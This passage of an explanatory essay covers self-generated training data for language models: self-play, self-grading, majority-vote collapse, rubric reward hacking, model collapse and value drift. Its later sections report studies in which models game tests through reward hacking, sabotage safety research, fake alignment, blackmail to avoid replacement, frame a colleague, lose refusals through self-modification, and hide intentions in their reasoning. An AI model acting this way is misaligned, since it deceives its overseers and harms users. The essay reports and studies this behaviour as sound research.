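where g is the gradient, which describes how the learner's weights would have to change to predict this sequence better, and δ is how far the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far. Suppose the learner has only two weights, and δ is (3, 0). A sequence it has already mastered has a g of about (0, 0) and earns nothing. A sequence of noise might have a g of (0, 2), which also earns nothing because it pulls in an unrelated direction. A sequence that builds on a half-learned pattern might have a g of (0.5, 0.2) and earn 1.5.

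A KL penalty keeps the generator close to an anchor policy that picks instructions at random, so the anchor contains no human data either.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data it had never trained on. They fitted the prediction error, L, to the amount of computation, C, with the curve

L = E + A · C^(−b).

E is the level at which the error stops falling, and b measures how quickly the error approaches it. The table compares b for self-play with published values for models trained on the same kind of data. The last column shows how much of the error above E disappears when self-play gets ten times as much computation.

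| Data | b, self-play | b, training on real data | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 | 25% |
| Small images | 0.066–0.145 | 0.065–0.10 | 14–28% |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 | 63% |

Practice on invented programs makes a network steadily better at predicting English, photographs and genomes. But a high b means only that the network approaches its final error, E, quickly, and E is higher without real data. The DNA figure is so far from published figures that Cowsik and colleagues treat it as an exception.

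The learner improved much more slowly when the researchers drew programs at random from the same language instead of using the generator's search. The generator had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas a sample of 164 million random programs contained none. On text and code, artificial grammars designed to resemble language worked better than self-play, but they worked worse on images, music and speech.

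Natural data had a small part in the experiment. The researchers chose the learning rates, batch size and strength of the KL penalty by checking which settings led to the best predictions of a mixture of web text and DNA. These few settings can't carry many facts about the world, but they could steer the generator towards the kinds of patterns that text and DNA contain. The researchers also picked the reward that worked best among several they had tried at small scale.

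In ordinary pretraining, a network first trained by self-play also needed 28% fewer tokens of real image data and 35% fewer tokens of audio than one starting from random weights, though most of its advantage had disappeared by the end of training. These savings don't account for the training done during self-play. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, more than 25,000 times fewer than the model behind R1-Zero, so the results may not hold at a useful scale.

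### Facts that computation can't supply

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by dividing what a model learns from data into two parts. General structure consists of patterns that turn up in many kinds of data, such as repetition, recursion and parts nested inside larger parts. Contingent facts depend on how one particular world happens to be. They write the prediction error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

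where N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of contingent information it has and D_u the amount of general structure. Self-play can keep increasing D_u, but D_c stays where it is, so the term containing it becomes part of the floor. This equation is a plausible interpretation that fits the curves. The experiment didn't measure D_c and D_u separately.

A network could learn from programs alone that an opening bracket usually has a closing one. It couldn't learn the name of the Danish prime minister or the year a treaty took effect, because any program it wrote would run the same way whatever those facts were.

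What people want is also a contingent fact, which a model cannot discover by practicing mathematics questions. R1-Zero's reward depended on the answer and the format, not the language of the reasoning, and the model mixed Chinese and English. To suit users' preferences, the developers made two changes for the released version, DeepSeek-R1. They added a reward for keeping to one language, although this slightly lowered the model's scores. They also had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, then used these examples to show a language model how to rewrite the rest.

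Some methods fall between learning from invented programs and learning directly from human text. In SPICE, short for Self-Play In Corpus Environments, one copy of a language model writes questions based on documents, and another copy tries to answer them without seeing the documents. The documents supply the subject matter and a check on the answers. Cowsik and colleagues describe a related approach that rewrites a small collection of documents in many ways and draws connections between them, which helps a model learn more of the facts in the documents.

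RL is an inefficient way to learn facts such as dates, because a wrong answer rules out only one possibility. A model guessing among 100 equally likely years will need about 50 attempts on average, even if it never repeats a guess, whereas a model trained on a sentence that states the year learns it directly. Self-play on documents is therefore probably better at teaching a model to reason with what it has read than at teaching it new facts. It also depends on the documents being right, because the model is rewarded for repeating their mistakes.

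## Synthetic data with no outside check

When a model practises answering questions about documents, a developer can check its answers against the documents. Essays, advice and facts that the model can't look up have no such check. A developer can still have the model write many answers and mark them, then train it on the ones it approves. Whether this helps depends on how much better the model is at judging answers than at producing them.

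### When a model can mark its own work

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and then approves 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. That leaves 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the approved answers are right, and training on them can raise the model's accuracy. If it had approved 80% of the wrong answers too, only 40% of the approved answers would be right, the same share as in the original 100, so the filtering would not have helped.

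Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation–verification gap. If J(f) is the accuracy of a model f, and f_g is the mix of answers left after a judge g has filtered them, then

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

In the example, the gap is 17 percentage points. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. The model's answers also have to vary in quality, or filtering can't select better ones, and the trained model has to reproduce the filtered answers faithfully.

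Song and colleagues had base models write 128 answers to each question and grade every one. On math problems, medium and large models had a positive gap as long as they reasoned before grading. The smallest models had no positive gap, although they could solve some of the problems. The table shows results for three models from the same family on two other tasks, trivia questions and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

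| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will probably give that date and then mark it correct, so filtering hardly helps with trivia. Checking a Sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits, but the smaller models couldn't do even that reliably. Song and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data contained many graded math solutions but very few graded Sudokus. If so, the ability to judge answers also comes partly from human data.

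The gains also run out quickly. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of filtering and training, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The share of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts also fell. A model may reject a rare correct answer because it looks unusual, and training then makes that answer even rarer.

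### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

The trivia result seems to conflict with *The Future of Facts*, by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026). They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right answers themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models could also recognise the old answers for longer than they could produce them.

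The pattern is similar for real facts that get little coverage on the web. When the researchers asked GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it could reject its own mistakes equally well, filtering out the answers it rejected would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

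That condition is doubtful. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves, whereas the models in *Mind the Gap* had to judge wrong answers they had produced, which are the ones they rate most plausible. This matters a great deal, because it is easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". Davidson and colleagues also didn't test whether filtering would improve a model's answers. The gap they found would help a user who already has two candidate answers, but it may not help a model that is training alone.

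They also found that when a fact changed and models were trained on the new answer, the models gave that answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Such a model would be bad at identifying which training examples were out of date.

Essays are harder to study because they have no answer key. Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that a model can prefer a stronger model's writing to its own even when it can't write as well. Such a model might improve by imitating its own best essays, but only as judged by its existing taste.

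### Sharpening

Shannon's inequality, which made AlphaGo Zero's learning look puzzling, also implies that a model trained only on its own answers cannot gain information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a model can still improve through sharpening, in which training shifts probability towards responses the model already rates highly. It's easy to calculate the probability a model assigns to a given response, but finding the most probable response can take an impractical amount of computation. Sharpening does some of this search during training, so that the model can give the better response straight away.

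The simplest self-reward is the logarithm of the probability that the original model, π₀, gives to a response y. With this reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the formula from the noughts-and-crosses example gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β).

Suppose a model gives three responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β at 0.5, sharpening changes these to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Accuracy rises from 50% to 78% if the first response is right, but falls from 30% to 17% if the second is right.

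Huang and colleagues tested sharpening by sampling 50 responses and keeping the one with the highest probability under the model. This often beat the usual shortcut of choosing the most probable word at each step. They also proved that filtering and imitation work only if the original model already assigns enough probability to good responses, although RL with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid this limit.

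### Training on majority votes

Another way to sharpen a model is to reward it for giving the answer it gives most often. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They gave each answer a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise, so training needed no answer key. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the most common answer will nearly always be right.

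At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on three sets of competition problems. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained by RL with the correct answers. With the third, a collection of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and reached about 75% of the final performance of RL with correct answers. Then its accuracy collapsed, and it began to write almost random text followed by the same final answer for every problem.

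Identical answers earn the full reward even when they are wrong, as with the agreement reward in the code-puzzle experiments, so the model could earn it without reading the problems. During the collapse, the reward rose suddenly while accuracy on separate tests fell.

The same model also improved when trained with random rewards, so some of its early gain may not have depended on the votes being right.

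Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. The first is to use correct answers to just 1% of the problems to decide when to stop training. The second is to take the votes once, from the original model, and keep those answers fixed, which worked about as well as repeated voting and was more stable. The last is to train on the easiest third of the problems, identified either from the correct answers or from how strongly the original model's answers agreed. The second and third methods can work without correct answers, but fixed votes preserve the original model's mistakes, and easy problems may not teach the model to solve hard ones.

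Later work has found similar failures with other self-generated rewards. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that several methods succeed early and then collapse, and that small training sets prevent the collapse. With few problems, a model can settle on an answer to each one separately, after which its answers to each problem all agree and training stops changing the model.

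Sharpening a model's answers to each problem separately can't explain why unrelated problems end up with the same answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this convergence to training on one problem also changing the model's answers to others. Removing the main change shared across problems prevented the first kind of collapse, but in a neural network the instability moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still fell.

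### Rewards from another model's judgement

Voting is no use for most advice or essays, because two good responses rarely match. Developers instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and ask a language model to grade the response. If a medical answer can earn 3 points for naming the likely cause and 2 for saying when to seek urgent help, an answer that does only the first gets a reward of 0.6. (Developers also use AI feedback to teach values.)

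The policy can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They compared the grades with those from a panel of three leading models not used in training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria.

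As training went on, the weak grader's rewards kept rising but the panel's scores levelled off. Among the criteria that the weak grader marked as newly satisfied since the previous check, all three panel members at first rejected 39% in medicine and 63% in science. By the end, they rejected 65% and 75%. With the stronger grader, the figures stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its peak improvement, while the one trained with the stronger grader continued to improve.

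In about a third of their mistakes, the weak and strong graders gave full credit to a response that met only part of a criterion. They also gave credit for claims that a response only implied, or for text that was on topic but didn't make the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a simple version of this error, in which graders reward empty assurances and generic safety advice even when the required content is missing.

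A better grader cannot correct a rubric that leaves something out. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These judges were also language models, so the comparison depends on how well they judge. Still, one would expect this result from rubrics that mostly reward including things, because an extra claim can earn a point even if it is wrong, and errors often aren't penalized.

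*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make this kind of exploitation harder by changing the reward so that a simple template no longer works reliably. The change requires no extra grading, but it doesn't ensure that the advice is right.

A model that grades itself can become overconfident. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026), agents that didn't calibrate their self-assessments against results from the environment rated up to 60% of their own actions positively but completed fewer tasks than calibrated agents. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) found that using a model's raw scores as rewards often made training unstable. The scores weren't comparable between questions, so a few highly rated attempts could dominate an update.

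Better self-grading may not be enough either. *S3Gym* (2026) compared agents' assessments of their own moves in games with the real rewards. Their assessments were less reliable when the result depended on hidden information or an opponent's strategy, and agents that graded themselves more accurately did not generally improve more. To improve, agents also had to turn the feedback into useful rules and try new strategies.

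### How imitation loses variety

These failures come from optimizing a faulty reward. Model collapse can happen without any reward, when each model is trained to imitate the output of the one before it.

Start with a bell curve that has a variance of 1. Draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to those numbers, throw the old curve away and repeat. The usual fit measures each number's distance from the sample's own average, which lies slightly closer to the numbers than the true average does. The fitted variance is therefore a little too small, and its expected value after k generations is

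(99/100)^k.

The expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation, leaving about 37% after 100 generations. A few runs that keep unusually high variance pull up this average, and half of all runs would end with less than about 13% of the original variance.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance corrects the 1% error, so the expected variance stays at 1. But the curve still collapses, because random changes in variance multiply from one generation to the next. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance goes to zero even with this correction. The collapse takes roughly as many generations as there are numbers in each sample, so larger samples delay it.

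Words can disappear in a similar way. If a word occurs once in a large text, and a model copies its frequency exactly, there is a 37% chance that the word won't appear in the model's own text of the same length. Once it is missing, a model trained only on that text cannot bring it back. Common words are much safer. Suresh and colleagues' formula gives a word that originally occurred 100 times at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations.

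*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made model collapse widely known. The researchers trained successive versions of a 125-million-parameter language model, each on text generated by the previous one. Later versions predicted real text less well, rare kinds of text tended to disappear, and new errors accumulated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model produced text about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

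### Keeping real data, or adding a checker

Throwing away the old data makes collapse much more likely. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, prediction errors grew. When the new stories were added to everything collected so far, errors stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories in this test were themselves written by GPT models, but they served as the fixed original.)

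The researchers also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If new data replaces old data, each generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the error added in generation i is proportional to 1/i², so the total always stays below 1.65 times the error added in the first generation. Using larger but entirely synthetic datasets only slows the growth in error.

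Even with accumulation, a model that generated faces got slowly worse, and its pictures lost details such as glasses. *Context Collapse* (2026) also describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that errors stay within a limit, because a model that doesn't get steadily worse can still do worse than one with the same amount of real data.

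An outside checker can help a model improve as well as prevent its decline. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. Its digits became sharp enough to resemble those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, they deteriorated badly. Each decision to keep or reject an image adds information from the checker, so the improvement doesn't contradict Shannon's inequality.

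Yi and colleagues proved for a simple model that repeated filtering moves the estimate towards the checker's central estimate, so the model eventually takes on the checker's errors. Suppose the true value is 2.0, the model starts at 1.5 and the checker's central estimate is 2.2. The model first gets closer to the truth, then passes it and settles at 2.2. A model that started at 1.9 would also settle there, further from the truth than it began. Stricter filtering changes how fast the model approaches 2.2, but not where it ends up.

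Synthetic text can also be based on real documents. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it scored 11 to 17 points higher than identical models trained on real text from Wikipedia or educational PDFs. It did worse on tests of broad web knowledge, which the limited set of articles didn't cover.

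The developers found that asking one large model to write all the questions produced too little variety, even when they changed the instructions. So they trained a separate model to write questions and varied the type, difficulty, language and style of each one. A leading language model had written the training examples for this question-writer, so human text also influenced the dataset indirectly, through that model. Synthetic text can pass on a model's traits as well as its knowledge.

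### What a closed system needs

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks when a closed system, one that receives nothing from outside, can continue to improve. An outside observer decides what counts as improvement but cannot tell the system, which has to use a substitute such as a reward function. Schaul argues that the system can master any ability if it meets three conditions:

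- Its feedback is informative and stays aligned with what the observer wants.
- Its experience covers everything the observer cares about.
- It has enough computation and memory.

Majority voting fails because its feedback becomes unreliable. The votes match the correct answers early in training, but later they reward the same answer to every problem. RL trains a model to fit its feedback, so it cannot fix feedback that is wrong. The bell curve fails because it loses coverage. Each generation can lose part of the original range and has no way to recover it. Repeated self-marking has both problems, since the generation–verification gap disappears and rare correct answers become rarer.

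A bigger model may be able to supply feedback that a smaller one cannot, since only the largest models could usefully grade their own Sudoku answers. But a bigger policy doesn't fix a weak grader. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with larger models, the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models exploited the weak grader at about the same rate as the 7-billion-parameter model.

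The conditions are more useful for diagnosing failures than for predicting success, because it is hard to know in advance whether feedback will stay aligned, and hard to tell from the system's own signals whether it has. In the voting experiment, the reward looked best after accuracy had collapsed. Most of the successful remedies add or preserve something from outside the system, such as a few correct answers, the original data or an independent checker.

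Schaul's example of a closed system is an agent that works with Lean and a collection of theorems until it proves the Riemann hypothesis. The November 2026 proof also used Lean, but with too much human help to count as the work of a closed system. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

For language more generally, Schaul proposes many narrow games, such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. A separate critic would decide which games were worth playing, perhaps after seeing what the system had learned from them. Judging games should be easier than judging every sentence, but the critic would still need to know what the observer wanted. Schaul expects developers of a real system to keep checking it from outside.

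## What happens to a model's values as it trains on its own experience

Schaul's outside observer will usually care about how a system behaves as well as what it can do. A model could become less honest as it gets better at mathematics, and a proof assistant would still reward its proofs. Whether self-generated experience changes a model's values depends on where those values came from and whether the new rewards support them, work against them or have no bearing on them.

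### Where a model's values come from

A language model first picks up values from human text. A base model can continue a conversation in the style of a patient teacher or a swindler, because its training data contained both. But pretraining makes some tendencies stronger than others. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) disputes the common assumption that a base model is a neutral starting point, citing evidence that models resist later training and tend to revert to behaviour they learned in pretraining.

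Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate chosen examples of behavior, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully and refuses dangerous requests. Preference training usually follows. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give answers like the preferred ones.

RL on mathematics, coding and other tasks with a checker typically comes last in training. The checker doesn't measure honesty, so RL reinforces a cheat that passes the tests as readily as it reinforces an honest solution.

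Earlier training stages also affect what a model learns from later ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different synthetic documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on identical examples. The models' final values differed depending on the documents. In one case, the documents linked a preference for certain cheeses to pro-American views, and training a model to have one of these traits led it to show the other.

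### What the KL penalty protects

During RL, a KL penalty can hold a model close to the values it already has. The noughts-and-crosses example gave the best policy for an anchor policy π₀, a reward r and a penalty of strength β. In full, it is

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(b) · exp( r(b)/β ), summed over all actions b.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the training objective shows why no other policy does better:

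average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

Suppose a model can tackle a coding problem honestly or cheat, and cheating earns 1 point more. The table shows how often the best policy cheats.

| Anchor's probability of cheating | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
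| 1% | 7% | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

A rare cheat stays rare under a strong penalty but becomes dominant under a weak one. The lower row somewhat overstates the risk in real training, because such a rare cheat may never come up during RL.

The penalty applies equally to legitimate discoveries. A new proof technique with an anchor probability of 1% and the same 1-point advantage would also rise to 7% or 99.6%, depending on the penalty's strength. Developers who want large skill gains from RL therefore have a reason to weaken the penalty, but doing so also weakens its protection of the model's values.

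Reasoning training often uses only a weak penalty for moving away from the anchor. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the anchor with the current policy every 400 steps, so the later anchors were products of RL. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, drops the penalty. These settings aren't directly comparable with the table, because such methods rescale the rewards and apply the penalty to each token, but they still allow large changes during RL. Leading AI companies rarely publish the settings they use.

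### Values that outlast further training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small Llama and Qwen models through fine-tuning and preference training. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training on WildChat, a dataset of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, raised a Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, almost all of it within the first 9% of training. Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The models picked up the leanings of their examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Models wrote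 the answers in both datasets, so example answers can pass on values without coming directly from people.

Preference training on two standard datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although support on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with another method. They found that the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar stances and differed mainly in style. They also built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training on these with direct preference optimisation, which learns straight from the pairs, raised support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, which had a KL penalty, changed it by at most 2 points, and weakening the penalty allowed more drift.

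The values set by fine-tuning lasted partly because later training rarely pushed the models away from them. Where the values changed, the models were learning the stances their training favoured, so the cause was not a lack of human data or a faulty reward. A model's opinions on immigration may also be a poor guide to whether it would cheat.

RL can keep a model close to its starting policy even without a KL penalty. Suppose a model is shown a handwritten digit and has to name any digit that is even if the one shown is even, or odd if it is odd. Given a picture of a 4, it answers 4 with probability 60%, 2 with 10%, 8 with 0.1%, and an odd digit the rest of the time. RL rewards every even answer, so the model can earn full reward by dropping the odd answers and keeping the even ones in the same proportions. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of only 0.36 from the original. Training the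 model to imitate examples in which the answer is always 8 would also give perfect results, but with a divergence of 6.9.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on a task like this and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. RL with no KL penalty left the language model's scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while imitation reached similar skill on the new task but eroded older abilities. The KL divergence from the original model predicted how much a model forgot. RL's advantage came from keeping the model close to the original, which imitation can also do. In the digit task, imitation did even better than RL when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's existing answers.

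This is encouraging for self-generated experience, since a model's own attempts reflect what it already does. But the benchmarks mostly measured skills and knowledge, not values. If a model can earn the reward only by cheating, even the smallest change that earns it will move the model towards cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a more direct test. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

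The documents' effects mostly faded. The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but when acting as agents they behaved about equally well on average. Scores rose during RL on six of the seven chat-based alignment tests. The exception was a test of whether the model would blackmail someone who planned to replace it. Some of the improvement may reflect better reasoning about what the questions meant. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that leaving safety examples out of RL is enough to spoil a model's values.

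### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A faulty reward can do much more damage. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents. They then trained it with RL in some of the company's real coding environments, where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and faked agreement with its developers' aims. Researchers call this kind of broad misbehaviour from narrow training emergent misalignment.

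Preventing the cheating avoided the problem, and more varied safety training also helped. So did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but the misbehaviour didn't spread to other situations.

The reward and the cheating are the same with or without the inoculation prompt, so the reward can't be the only cause of emergent misalignment. A likely explanation is that models learn from human text to associate cheating with dishonest or hostile characters, so rewarding a model for cheating makes it behave more like such a character in general. If so, emergent misalignment comes from a faulty reward combined with human data, not from a lack of human data. AlphaGo Zero was trained without human text, so it had no such association.

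Two replications from 2026 found different amounts of misalignment. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four public models with 7 to 120 billion parameters at the UK AI Security Institute. When the instructions described the cheats, all four models learned to use them at most of the KL penalties they tried, even though the models were also told not to. A 32-billion-parameter model learned to cheat faster with a weaker penalty.

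Broad misalignment was less consistent. In the worst runs of this kind, the average rate across the tests was only 4–6%, and most of it came from two scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system for detecting misaligned AI. In the other, it was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. A model that had learned about the cheats from documents framed the colleague 65% of the time, but its overall increase in misalignment was less clear, because a comparison model that couldn't cheat had also become more misaligned.

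Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result in *Shallow Beliefs* with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so honest solutions would fail. The runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost every time and became more misaligned on a combination of ten measures. With an inoculation prompt, misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found no clear benefit from inoculation, but they tested it on a much smaller model.

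Jose and Stastny also tried inoculating the model before RL by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then endorsed reward hacking and kept defending it when challenged. Yet after RL it was more misaligned than the model that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

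Documents did influence later training when they created a new association between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. The researchers suggest that their 200 million tokens of documents were too few to override an association the model had learned in pretraining. The experiment used only one model and one training environment, but it shows that a model's stated beliefs can be a poor predictor of how RL will change it.

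Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the situations in which it was trained. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an ordinary RL run. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 alignment benchmarks than a model given the same amount of RL without the trait training. Training these traits only in conversations about health also improved behaviour in other areas. People had chosen the traits, so the reward contained information about human values that a test suite lacks.

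### Agents that modify themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the models that Absolute Zero had trained on self-made code puzzles. All of them responded unsafely to harmful requests more often than before this training, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training and checked a model every ten steps, its safety declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

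The puzzle answers were marked correctly using Python, so the decline in safety didn't come from a faulty reward in the usual sense. A lack of human examples is a plausible cause, because the puzzles gave the models no practice at refusing. But the experiment didn't include the same models trained on human-written coding problems, and earlier studies found that harmless fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken safety. The starting models also hadn't had the safety training of a finished chatbot. Some of the decline may simply be due to the models getting better at carrying out requests of every kind.

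Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) had already reported that Llama-3.1-8B, when trained with this method, occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which the paper called an "uh-oh moment". In the paper's example, the proposer planned a puzzle to outsmart both machines and less intelligent humans. The proposer's reward favours puzzles that the solver often fails, which may have encouraged this language, but one example isn't enough to tell whether self-play caused it.

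Agents can also change their behaviour without changing their weights, by saving notes about past tasks. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, collect strategies from three rounds of software repairs. With these notes in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat the notes only as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. A KL penalty during training would not have prevented the change, because the notes caused it.

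The notes were about ordinary repairs, so a faulty reward seems an unlikely cause. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined cases in which retrieved experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that even harmless notes can override safety constraints because they focus on actions to take. Notes on successful repairs contain few examples of when to refuse, so the agent lacked experience of refusing.

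In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour became much less safe because its ratings measured whether customers were pleased, not whether refunds were justified. The agent behaved acceptably for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned from this that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety had suddenly dropped by round 60.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. For example, an assistant might learn from one task to include access details in its messages, then later disclose them to someone who doesn't need them. The self-modifying assistants usually completed more tasks than unmodified copies, but also made safety mistakes that the copies avoided. Because the benchmark searches for sequences of tasks that produce such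 mistakes, it shows that they can happen, not how often they would in normal use. The reward during learning was incomplete because it covered only whether the task was complete, and no human examples showed the assistants when to stop applying a useful habit.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, argues that unrestricted self-improvement inherently causes such erosion, because safety training can reduce performance and selecting for performance will tend to undo it. In OpenAI's experiment, however, most alignment scores rose during RL without safety training, which is evidence that the erosion isn't inevitable.

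### Reasoning that becomes harder to trust

Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but rewarding only the final answer does nothing to keep that reasoning readable. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, partly because of such a reward and partly because it lacked human demonstrations. Schoen and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim" and "watchers" in unusual ways, but too little is public about o3's training to assign a cause.

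Readable reasoning can also be misleading. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, models wrote about solving a problem honestly, then submitted a cheat. This happened more often with a KL penalty of 0.02 than with none. The penalty may have kept the wording close to the anchor policy's, in which talk of cheating is rare, while the faulty reward still favoured the cheat. If so, a penalty could preserve the appearance of good values better than it preserves good conduct. The comparison involved very few runs, and the researchers don't claim to have established the effect.

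A model rewarded for good-looking reasoning may learn to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. OpenAI accidentally rewarded reasoning this way in some of its RL training, then concluded that doing so had probably not made the affected models much harder to monitor. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judges that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised.

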